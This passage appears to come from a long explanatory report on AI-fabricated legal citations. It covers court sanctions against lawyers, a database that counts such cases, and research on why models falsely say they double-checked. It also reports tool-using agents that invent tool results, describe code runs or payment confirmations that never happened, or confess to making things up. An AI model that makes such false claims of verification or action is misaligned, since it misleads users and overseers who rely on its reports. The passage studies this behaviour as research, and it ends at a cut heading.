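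In August, with a hearing already scheduled, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. That page is in the middle of *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal that begins on page 41. He meant to cite a New York decision against a different company, and he had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit. He told the court that the mistake had occurred "while double checking" the citations.

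To show that the citation was real, Feldman sent Failla a screenshot of a Google Scholar search for "himmelstein consumer". The results included a real case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist.*, which he argued settled the matter. But its citation, 931 F. Supp. 2d 48, was not in his brief, and the decision dealt with a credit reporting law and did not mention the New York statute he was discussing. He had found a case with a similar name, which is easy to mistake for verifying the citation. The correct case was the first result in the same screenshot.

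To test Feldman's claim that he had double-checked, Failla compared it with the screenshot, the earlier filings and his own testimony. He had said that he took the screenshot after writing the brief, and also that he had chosen the wrong case from a search like the one it showed while writing the brief. She concluded that AI had produced the citation and that he had failed to verify it.

### Why the client lost the case

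Failla struck out Affable's motion and entered default judgment, so Affable lost the claims against it without a decision on its defence. Courts call this a terminal sanction and use it only in extreme circumstances. She considered five factors, all of which counted against Feldman: bad faith, harm to the other parties, whether the misconduct formed a pattern, whether the lawyer had corrected it, and whether he was likely to repeat it.

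The most important factor was Feldman's pattern of conduct. He filed false citations in three documents, two of them after the court had warned him. He also told MacMull that he had notified the court of the errors when he had not, and asked MacMull to check his new draft. Failla wrote that she objected to his knowing use of poor methods, his refusal to verify, and his failure to be honest once the problem came to light, rather than to the use of AI as such.

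Affable itself had written none of this. Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision, *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, which holds that a client must accept the consequences of its chosen lawyer's acts. This is arguably harsh on a client with no practical way to check its lawyer's citations. Failla acknowledged that the step was extraordinary, but she considered lesser sanctions and decided that none would be enough. The judgment was therefore a response to repeated misconduct, not the usual penalty for trusting an AI checker; Wilkins, who admitted a single bad filing, paid $1,000.

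Failla also wrote that even if Feldman's story were true, he would have broken Rule 11, because he had submitted cases without reading them. The number of AI reviews therefore did not affect whether he had done his duty.

### An AI edit after the research was done

In *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, a Connecticut Supreme Court case, the lawyers used Lexis for their research, then used ChatGPT to remove duplicate passages, format the filings and bring them within the word limit. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) reports that they told the court ChatGPT had altered their legal arguments and they had not noticed. They had filed the brief on 9 January 2026 and a list of corrections on 13 February. Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor* quotes their explanation that the AI had "intuitively made changes to the brief".

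On 31 July the court ordered one of the lawyers to take further legal education. It found that negligent use of ChatGPT had caused seven errors in the filings, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*. The lawyers' explanation resembles the one that Failla rejected in *Flycatcher*, where Feldman also said that AI had damaged a sound brief. But the Connecticut lawyers gave a simple account of a known edit, while Feldman gave several contradictory accounts.

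The lawyers had not asked ChatGPT to check anything. They described the problem as a change they hadn't noticed, not a false assurance. A language model usually shortens a passage by generating it again, token by token, so it can change a quotation or page number that was correct in the draft. Someone who asks for a shorter text may not expect the request to affect its legal content. Lawyers can catch such changes by comparing the two versions in a word processor, without asking the model what it changed.

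*Kosel* and *Brooks* show why citations and quotations have to be checked again after an AI rewrites a text, even if the earlier work was sound. Research on Lexis or a clerk's review verifies only the version that existed at the time.

### What the count of cases measures

Most published counts of these cases come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them from US courts. Demir cites the latest figure, 2,203.

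The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material that AI had hallucinated. An allegation by the other side is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. He does not try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The early entries show how broad this definition is. In one from Brazil, a lawyer attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT to a request to join an election case. In another, an Australian court noted that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, and said only that he had perhaps used an AI program. *Mata* is a single entry, although Charlotin counted ten fabricated authorities in it.

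A mistake enters the database only if someone files it, another person notices it, and a judge decides to write about it, so many are probably missing. WBHM's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* reports that Charlotin suspects there are "many, many, many more" cases, because courts and parties find the subject embarrassing.

The count therefore doesn't measure how often models fabricate citations. Calculating that rate requires dividing the number of fabricated citations by the number of AI-written citations that people file, and nobody knows the second number. If models fabricated half as often as they did last year, but three times as many people filed documents written with them, the number of affected filings would rise by about half even though each document was less likely to contain a fabrication. The count would also rise if detection improved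 or judges became more willing to name the problem. Liu and colleagues could measure a rate in their drafting experiment because they knew the total number of citations.

The growth is still evidence that courts have more of these cases. In February 2026, a federal appeals court noted that Charlotin had identified 239 cases of hallucination by US lawyers. In October, Vaquill AI counted about 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Another 885 involved people who represented themselves, about 59% of the US total.

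The database has even less information about false verification claims. It records who used the AI, which tool they used if known, what kind of false material they filed and what the court did about it. It has no category for what the AI told its user about checking. Even the entry for *Mata*, which describes the fake opinions and the lawyers' conduct in some detail, does not mention ChatGPT's statement that it had double-checked. If an AI falsely claimed to have checked a case that was real, the database would not count it, because the court would have nothing to object to.

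### The duty of the person who signs

US courts have mostly applied rules that predate language models. Rule 11's duty of reasonable inquiry, which Castel applied in *Mata*, also applies to people who represent themselves. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. Asking an AI about a case does not meet this requirement. Failla applied the same test to Feldman.

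The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which interprets the model rules of conduct on which states base their own. Vaquill AI quotes the opinion's statements that lawyers must review AI output carefully before using it in court, so that they tell the court nothing false, and that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" ("GAI" means generative AI). That flexibility seems sensible for the many things lawyers do with AI, such as summarising emails, but *Park* sets a clearer minimum for cases cited in federal briefs.

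Some courts and regulators have decided to spell out the duty:

- In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges required lawyers and people representing themselves to verify independently all citations and evidence that AI produces. According to Steele (2026), in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, someone who ignores the rule can lose the case. A signature on a filing now also certifies that the signer has complied, as Steele reports.
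- The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires that the authorities people cite exist and support the point.
- The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers must verify that their authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir describes both proposals.

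The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate for AI use but decided that the existing rules were enough. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, where a lawyer's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks of using AI without verifying its output. It fined the lawyer $2,500 and said that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

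Both sides of the argument about new rules put the duty on the signer, so they mainly disagree about how best to remind people of it. A specific rule may help people without a lawyer, who are unlikely to have read *Park*, but it adds little for lawyers, who already had to read the cases.

Lawyers who use specialist legal products are also still responsible for checking the output. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with an AI tool made for legal research. All the cases cited were real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases decided. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. It refused to pay him for the appeal, although it credited his prompt and candid response.

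An AI's assurance is therefore no defence to a charge that the signer failed to verify the citations. It could still affect the penalty, because some sanctions require bad faith, and a lawyer who sincerely believed a chatbot may have been only careless. Schwartz's lawyers made this argument in *Mata* in 2023, when it was more plausible than it is now because few lawyers knew that a chatbot could invent a case. Asking the chatbot can also count against the lawyer, because someone who types "is this case real?" has some doubt about it, and failing to look the case up may then amount to conscious avoidance.

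## Why a model asked to check its own citation says yes

Someone who asks a chatbot "is this case real?" wants it to look the case up. A language model without tools can't do that, but it will still answer. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the answer might be a false yes, but they have tested these mostly on arithmetic, general knowledge and academic references, so the results may not fully apply to case law.

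### From the question to the answer

In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "is varghese a real case". The software joined the conversation so far into one text, with markers showing which parts came from Schwartz and which from the model. The model then generated its answer token by token, as it had generated the original citation.

The model used the same parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, both times. Only the input had changed, and Schwartz's question contained no information about whether the case existed. A chatbot like this one does no work on a conversation between answers, because the model runs again only when the user sends another message. ChatGPT's later phrase "Upon double-checking" therefore describes a check between two answers that did not happen.

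Many newer models are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before giving the visible answer. A model can use this step to recall more about a case and compare the details, which may well improve the answer. But the reasoning comes from the same parameters that produced the citation, so it does not verify the citation.

Even when a model answers from memory, its yes could be useful evidence that a case exists. Recognising a real case may be easier than recalling its page number, so a model that answers based on recognition might say yes to most real cases and no to most invented ones.

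### Consistency with the earlier answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether one mistake leads a model into others. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, and were usually wrong. The models then made up facts to support the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

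Zhang and colleagues showed each false supporting claim to the model that had made it, in a new session without the original answer. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers use the term "snowballing" for these mistakes, which a model makes to support a wrong answer but can identify separately. They suggest that snowballing happens because training teaches models to continue a text consistently, so a wrong answer makes false support for it more likely.

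The models gave far fewer wrong answers when asked to think step by step. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

Both models are now obsolete, but Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect in later ones with a cleaner test. He planted the same error in two places. In one version the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and added "The answer is 3". In the other, the model's own reply already contained those words, and the model had to continue from there. He defined the "blind spot" as follows:

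blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy here is the share of attempts that reach the right final answer despite the error. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same error appeared in the user's message and in the model's own answer.

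Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in the usual datasets for training chat models contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large reasoning datasets contain 30 and 170. Training a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked even better. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its own output, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. What happens inside the model is less clear. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier methods for improving self-correction did not explain why generating a token makes its error harder to detect.

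Consistency is a plausible cause of the false yes in *Mata*, but probably not the whole cause. Tsui didn't ask the models he tested to check anything, so his figures measure whether a model corrects itself unprompted, and a direct question is a stronger cue. He also took errors that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

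Many invented citations probably belong in that last group. A model can tell that 13 × 745 is not 9,677 by multiplying, but it may have learned nothing that contradicts the existence of *Varghese*. Starting a new chat removes the influence of the earlier answer but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The South African judge in *Mavundla* presumably asked about the nonexistent case in a new chat, and ChatGPT still confirmed it.

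### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to go along with what a user assumes, which researchers call "sycophancy". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or academic papers on the subject. Most of the models objected less often when the false statement came inside a request. Across all the requests, 65.3% of replies contained some objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with affirmation.

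Schwartz's prompt "Provide case law in support" assumed that such case law existed, while "is varghese a real case" was a direct question. Agreement with the user therefore helps explain why ChatGPT invented the cases, but it explains less well why ChatGPT confirmed them. If anything, Schwartz's last question, "Are the other cases you provided fake", made "yes" the agreeable answer. ChatGPT said they were real, which fits a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers better than a tendency to agree with the user. However, this is only one exchange with an old model.

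Newer models don't say yes to everything. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models whether a particular article of a data protection law governs a particular subject. Half the questions named the wrong article, such as "Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification to the supervisory authority?" (Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers moving one's data between services.) The models accepted the wrong article in 19.2% of 52 replies and rejected it in 63.5%. They did no better when the article was correct, confirming it only 57.7% of the time.

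These conditions were easier for the models than Schwartz's. All the articles in the yes-or-no questions existed, the models had not proposed the wrong ones themselves, and the instructions allowed "unsure" as an answer.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and colleagues set a task closer to the lawyer's. They gave models paragraphs of legal analysis and asked them to find and correct any wrong volume numbers, page numbers or report series. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scored 55. Both scored below 7 when they had to name the authorities themselves, so checking citations seems easier than producing them.

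However, some of the checking scores are hard to interpret. One related task was to decide whether a cited case was the right authority and to name the right one if it wasn't. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, although the small model had scored almost zero at recalling authorities. The small model is very unlikely to have learned more case law than Claude, so its high score probably comes partly from how the researchers built or graded the task. The scores also combine correct and incorrect citations, so they don't show how often a model accepted an incorrect one.

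### Reviewing an answer without new information

A user who distrusts an answer can ask the model to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on school mathematics and commonsense questions. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using that review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point in mathematics, but a single round cut its accuracy on the commonsense questions from 75.8% to 38.1%.

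Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that the gains came from using the answer key. A program compared each answer with the key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The key provided an outside check on the answers, as a legal database does for a citation.

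The wording of the request also mattered. Llama 2 initially scored 62.0% in mathematics. Its score fell to 43.5% after one round with a prompt telling it to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and report any serious problems. With the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", it fell only to 58.0%. Neither prompt gave the model new information about the problem. These models often abandoned a right answer under review, so a habit of confirming their own answers doesn't fully explain their failure.

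The paper's title is out of date as a general statement about models. Tsui's results show reasoning models recovering from many mathematical errors in their own answers. A model can find a mathematical error by working through the problem again, but it can't calculate the page on which a decision begins, so better reasoning will probably help less with citations. Better reasoning can still help a model find contradictions in an invented opinion, such as the change of plaintiff halfway through *Varghese*, or lead it to report that it can't confirm a case.

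### Gaps attract more scrutiny than false details

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, studied what makes a model object to a question. He took arithmetic word problems and added a fact that the problem did not support. One problem asked for a total in dollars, and the added fact was either that a man named Jones was born in Ohio or that he sold each item for $3. Given Jones's birthplace, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. Given the price, it multiplied 14 items by $3 and answered $42.

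The problem supported neither fact, but the model could use the price in a calculation. With usable facts, the four models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often. For the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, the rate fell from 91% to 79% when the added fact was about a person in the problem.

Models may accept invented citations partly because the citations look complete. The invented "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" has a name, volume, page, court and year. If models' tendency to notice missing details more readily than false ones carries over to law, they would be more likely to question a citation with no page number than a complete but false one.

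The experiment differs from that situation because the models were small and, in the main test, had no instruction to reject unsupported facts. Madiraju points out that someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may just want the model to do the calculation on that assumption.

He also asked the models to judge finished solutions, expecting them to be more lenient about invented facts than about missing steps. Instead, the largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact and only 5% of those with a missing step, while the smaller ones showed no difference. The main result is therefore about what makes a model object unprompted and doesn't show how well a model checks on request.

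### Writing like someone who has checked

Consistency, agreement and lack of knowledge can all explain why a model falsely says yes, but they don't explain why it writes "Upon double-checking, I found". Most likely, the model is imitating human writing. People who write "I double-checked and the case does exist" have usually looked the case up, but that sentence is the only trace of the search in the text. A model that learns to predict such text can learn when the sentence is likely to appear, such as after someone doubts a claim, without learning to do the search.

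Some details in the records fit this explanation. ChatGPT apologized to Schwartz for a confusion that the screenshots don't show, and the apology reads like a stock phrase rather than a description of the conversation. In another of Madiraju's tests, a model had to answer a question about a passage, and the question contained an invented figure. Some replies falsely attributed the figure to the passage with the words "The passage states", as if the model had just checked.

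The evidence that models learn to claim checks by imitating their training text is still indirect. Tsui showed that adding examples of self-correction to the training data makes models correct themselves more, so habits of this kind depend on training text. A direct test would vary how often phrases such as "I double-checked" appear in the training text and count the resulting false claims of verification. Reassuring answers may also get higher ratings in post-training, which would strengthen the habit.

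### Asking who wrote it

A user can avoid the yes-or-no question. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They had six models each list 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles, and labelled a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. By this test, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

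They then compared two ways of using the same model to detect invented references. In the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether the reference existed and took the share of yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked who the authors were in three separate sessions and measured how far the lists of names agreed. The paper gives the example of "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", a title the model had made up. The model said that the reference existed but named different authors each time. A model that has learned about a real paper should keep giving the same authors, but for an invented paper it has to make up names again in each session.

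Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4 the two methods were about equally good, with scores of 0.887 for the best direct question and 0.878 for the indirect method. The score is the chance that a real reference is rated higher than an invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model.

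These figures are respectable for a check that uses no outside source. But a lawyer who asks only once gets much less information than the direct method provides, because one yes doesn't show whether the other nine answers would have been no.

The indirect method also fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, in all three sessions, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The same could easily happen with a fake case such as *Zicherman*, which has the same name as a real Supreme Court decision. A model might describe the real decision consistently and so appear to confirm the fake citation.

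For a case citation, the equivalent would be to ask in separate sessions which judge wrote the opinion and what the dispute was about. In a single session, a model can copy or build on its earlier answers, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. Agrawal and colleagues call their own methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and note that consulting a publication index would be more accurate.

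### How much a yes lowers the risk

The value of a yes depends on how often the model also answers yes for fabricated citations. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of citations. The other figures in this example are assumed. Suppose the model answers yes for 95% of fabricated citations and 99% of genuine ones. Suppose also that a legal database finds a match for 98% of genuine citations and, because of errors in its records or in the search, for 1% of fabricated ones.

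Of 10,000 citations, 657 are fabricated and 9,343 are genuine. The table shows how many of each pass the check.

| Citations kept | Fabricated | Genuine | Chance that a kept citation is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 657 | 9,343 | 6.57% |
| Those the model calls real | 624 | 9,250 | about 6.3% |
| Those the database finds | 7 | 9,156 | about 0.07% |

The general formula is

chance of fabrication after a pass = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

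where f is the share of citations that are fabricated, a is the share of fabricated citations that pass, and b is the share of genuine citations that pass. A check is informative only if a is much smaller than b. The model in this example gives the right answer for about 93% of citations, which sounds good, but nearly all of that comes from saying yes to citations that were genuine anyway.

The effect on a whole brief is just as small. If the model calls all thirty citations in a brief real, the chance that at least one is fabricated falls only from 87% to about 86%, compared with about 2% if the database finds all thirty.

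A "no" from the model is more useful than a "yes". The model rejects 33 fabricated citations and 93 genuine ones, so about 26% of the rejected citations are fabricated, four times the original rate. A rejected citation therefore needs looking up, but deleting it without a lookup would usually remove a real case.

The 95% assumption may be too harsh on current models. In Alrajeh's test, models accepted 19.2% of the wrong articles and 57.7% of the right ones. With those rates in the formula, a yes would lower the chance of fabrication from 6.57% to about 2.3%, but the model would fail to confirm 42% of the genuine citations. Models may accept their own inventions more than 19.2% of the time, since whatever led a model to write a citation may also lead it to accept it. None of the experiments described here measured how often the strongest current models say yes to cases they have just invented.

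### Apologies and confessions

Users who find a false citation often ask the chatbot to explain itself. Neilson (2026) describes several such exchanges in *Blame the chatbot*, an August article for *Lawyers Weekly*. She asked ChatGPT and Claude for lists of Australian cases, and at first they did well. When she asked for ten cases featuring emojis, they gave only four to six and did not invent the rest, even when she pressed them.

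ChatGPT later got one citation wrong in a list of cases on native title, the land rights of Indigenous Australians. When asked why, it replied that it had "presented citations as verified when I had not actually checked them". It also cited a nonexistent case in an answer about a High Court decision, then wrote that it had answered "from inference and memory". It then wrote that it was at fault and proposed changes to its behaviour.

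These answers sound more honest than the one Schwartz received, but they are also self-reports. ChatGPT generated them after Neilson had pointed out a problem, and an apology with an explanation usually follows such a complaint. The admission that it had not checked may be true, but confirming it would require a record of whether ChatGPT ran a search before the first answer, and the article doesn't include one.

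A model's statement that it fabricated something can also be false. Neilson reports that an Australian judge, Douglas Humphreys, asked ChatGPT about one of his own judgments, which was publicly available. ChatGPT replied "I completely fabricated those details" and said that a judgment from the previous Friday did not exist. The article doesn't make clear whether this was the judgment he had asked about. If it was, ChatGPT wrongly said it had made up a real judgment.

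One way to test confessions would be to challenge correct citations in the same words. If the model apologises just as readily for those, its apology is not evidence that a citation is false. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk, at least with older models, which often abandoned correct answers when asked to review them.

The same problem arises with stronger models. Sánchez (2026) audited how well AI agents answer questions about financial documents. His September paper, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped him with the paper. The model gave him accurate tables of results, but it misdescribed what one of his programs did, said the paper had no test of questions requiring several linked look-ups, and predicted reviewers' criticisms from a study design it had not checked. Fable 5 wrote, "The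 tables were real; the fabrications were mine," after Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged them and went to the source documents.

The confession combines claims that need different evidence. Sánchez could check the statements about his program and his paper against the files. Fable 5 also wrote that its false statements had not been errors of memory and that it had invented them "to sound complete". No project file could confirm this explanation of why it produced the text. The explanation would have to come from accurate introspection, and a plausible motive is not evidence that the model introspected accurately.

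The confession also included a new assurance that the tables were real. This was true, but Sánchez could know it only from the result files. A reader who took the admission as a sign of honesty might have accepted the tables without checking them.

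## False reports of searches and reviews by models that have tools

The version of ChatGPT that Steven Schwartz questioned almost certainly had no way to look up a case. Many current products can look up cases because they connect the model to a search engine, a database or a folder of files. A statement such as "I checked the case" can therefore be true, and the software's record of its actions usually shows when it is false.

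### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, which the surrounding software carries out. This exchange is called a tool call. The software first lists the available tools in the prompt, usually with each tool's name, purpose and required details. To look up a case, the model might write the name of a search tool followed by "925 F.3d 1339". The software recognises this as a request, pauses the model, sends the citation to the database and adds the reply to the text, and the model then continues with the reply as part of its input.

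An "agent" is a model that can make many tool calls in a row, choosing each one based on the last result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, and takes in the result before reasoning again. The software records all messages, calls and results in a transcript.

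When a model searches a database, the software copies the database's result into the transcript, but the model generates its own report of the search. Most software does not compare the two before showing the report to the user. The model can therefore write "I searched and found the case" after a search that found it, a search that failed, or no search at all.

With a complete transcript, a model's claim to have searched is much easier to test than ChatGPT's claim in *Mata* was. The transcript shows whether a search ran. If one did, its result became part of the model's input, but the model may still have misread or ignored it.

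### When no call takes place

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release and gave it no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. o3 gave a number that was not prime and described a program it claimed to have used to confirm that the number was prime. When the user challenged it, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake and still claimed that the program had run. In other conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

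As in *Mata*, the model's answer contained an error, and the model also made a separate false claim about how it had checked the answer. The researchers were looking for conversations like these, so their study doesn't show how often ordinary users encountered such claims.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models with tools that simulated services such as a weather report, a calendar and a patient database. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could work out what a correct call would have returned. A run counted as fabricated if the model got no output from any tool but still reported a result or action that required a tool. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and one small Qwen model to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 38.5%.

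Gurram was studying how errors spread, so in these runs the software changed one detail of the model's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. This change can't explain the fabrications, because they occurred in runs where the model made no call. The rates are probably too low, since Gurram's rule caught only about two thirds of the cases that a language model acting as a judge flagged.

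The main cause was a fault in the software. The commercial models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model wrote a request and a final answer together. For example, a model asked about the weather in London might write a request for the forecast and then immediately state a temperature. Gurram's software gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without sending the request. The transcript of such a run contains a search request that was never sent, which someone skimming it could mistake for a real search.

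Software that stops the model after each tool request would prevent most of these cases. One Qwen model made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's software, but in 93.5% when it used its own built-in request format. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular setup.

The models still differed in what they wrote when no call had run. According to the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of its 30 runs without a call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 29 of 120 such runs. In the other runs, a model might refuse, leave a placeholder, or write only what it intended to do. Fabrication was nearly as common with real tools as with simulated ones. In a smaller test on 320 pairs of tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

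Fabricated results can also look good to anyone who reads only the answers. On a separate set of 306 runs with unaltered requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on a simple test that checked for words from a reference text. Its score fell to 5.6% when Gurram compared the runs with what the tools should have returned. The model had run no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers passed the simple test because they named the right city or event.

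### Claims to have seen a result

An agent can also make several real calls but leave out the one that would confirm its work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea saw this when they tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as sending staff emails and booking flights. In one run, an agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email included no attachment. Earlier in the run, the agent had reasoned that it would not be able to attach the file, so the correct information was already in its input.

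In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the "Pay" button. The tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent took no snapshot but wrote that it could see the message "Payment has been completed". When it later looked at the page, the payment form was still there. It clicked again, took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then added two flights to a calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete.

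This is the same kind of false verification claim that ChatGPT made in *Mata*, except that the agent had a tool it could have used to check. Once the agent had written that it could see a confirmation, that sentence became part of its input, and its later steps built on it. Baek and colleagues describe these cases from a review of transcripts and do not report how often they occur.

### A call that looks up the wrong thing

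A search may run successfully but look up the wrong thing. Gurram's main experiment tested this by comparing each run containing an altered request with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. In 277 cases, the model solved the task on the unaltered run and the altered request ran without an error. The final result of the altered run was wrong in 186 of these cases (67%). The models seldom noticed that the result was for a different city or patient and then repeated the call correctly.

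A model in this position could truthfully write that it had run a search, and the transcript would show the call. To find the mistake, a reader would have to compare the details of the request with the question. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* made a similar mistake without AI. He searched Google Scholar, found a case with a similar name and offered it as proof that his citation was real.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

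Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model reports when it calls a tool correctly but the tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about invented records of fictional organisations, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, so that a model could not know the answers from training. The software forced the model to call the right tool and then always returned something unusable.

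The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the result did not support, including a garbled one such as "#Zx!!" presented as the account balance. They also counted a response as dishonest if it withheld the value but invented a reason, such as a rule against looking at account balances. Nearly all the dishonest responses gave a value. The researchers used "dishonest" to mean a mismatch between the response and the tool's result, regardless of any intent to deceive.

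The main tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions whose answers the tool was supposed to provide. When the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Removing that instruction lowered the rate to 10.2%. The rate was 24.7% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a software framework for building agents. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

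The kind of failure mattered much more than the prompt did. The table gives the results for the prompt with the 14.1% rate, based on 86 questions for each kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
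| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model always passed on errors that the tool reported, but when the tool reported success without supplying a value, the model often failed to work out from the contents that the call had failed. It was most likely to go wrong when something other than a real value appeared where the answer should have been. Across 5,111 responses, the researchers found only one that supplied a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

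The researchers removed most of the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt. It told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to write "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction that only told the model to verify the result lowered the rate to 6.5%. The researchers think the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The same addition helped less with the CrewAI prompt, where the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on half of the subject areas.

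All the tools in this benchmark failed, so these figures don't show whether the added line would also make a model report failure after a successful search. Most of the results come from one model that Google has since replaced, and a related Google model judged the responses. Three other models also fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value, so that effect is not limited to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

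### When the work is incomplete

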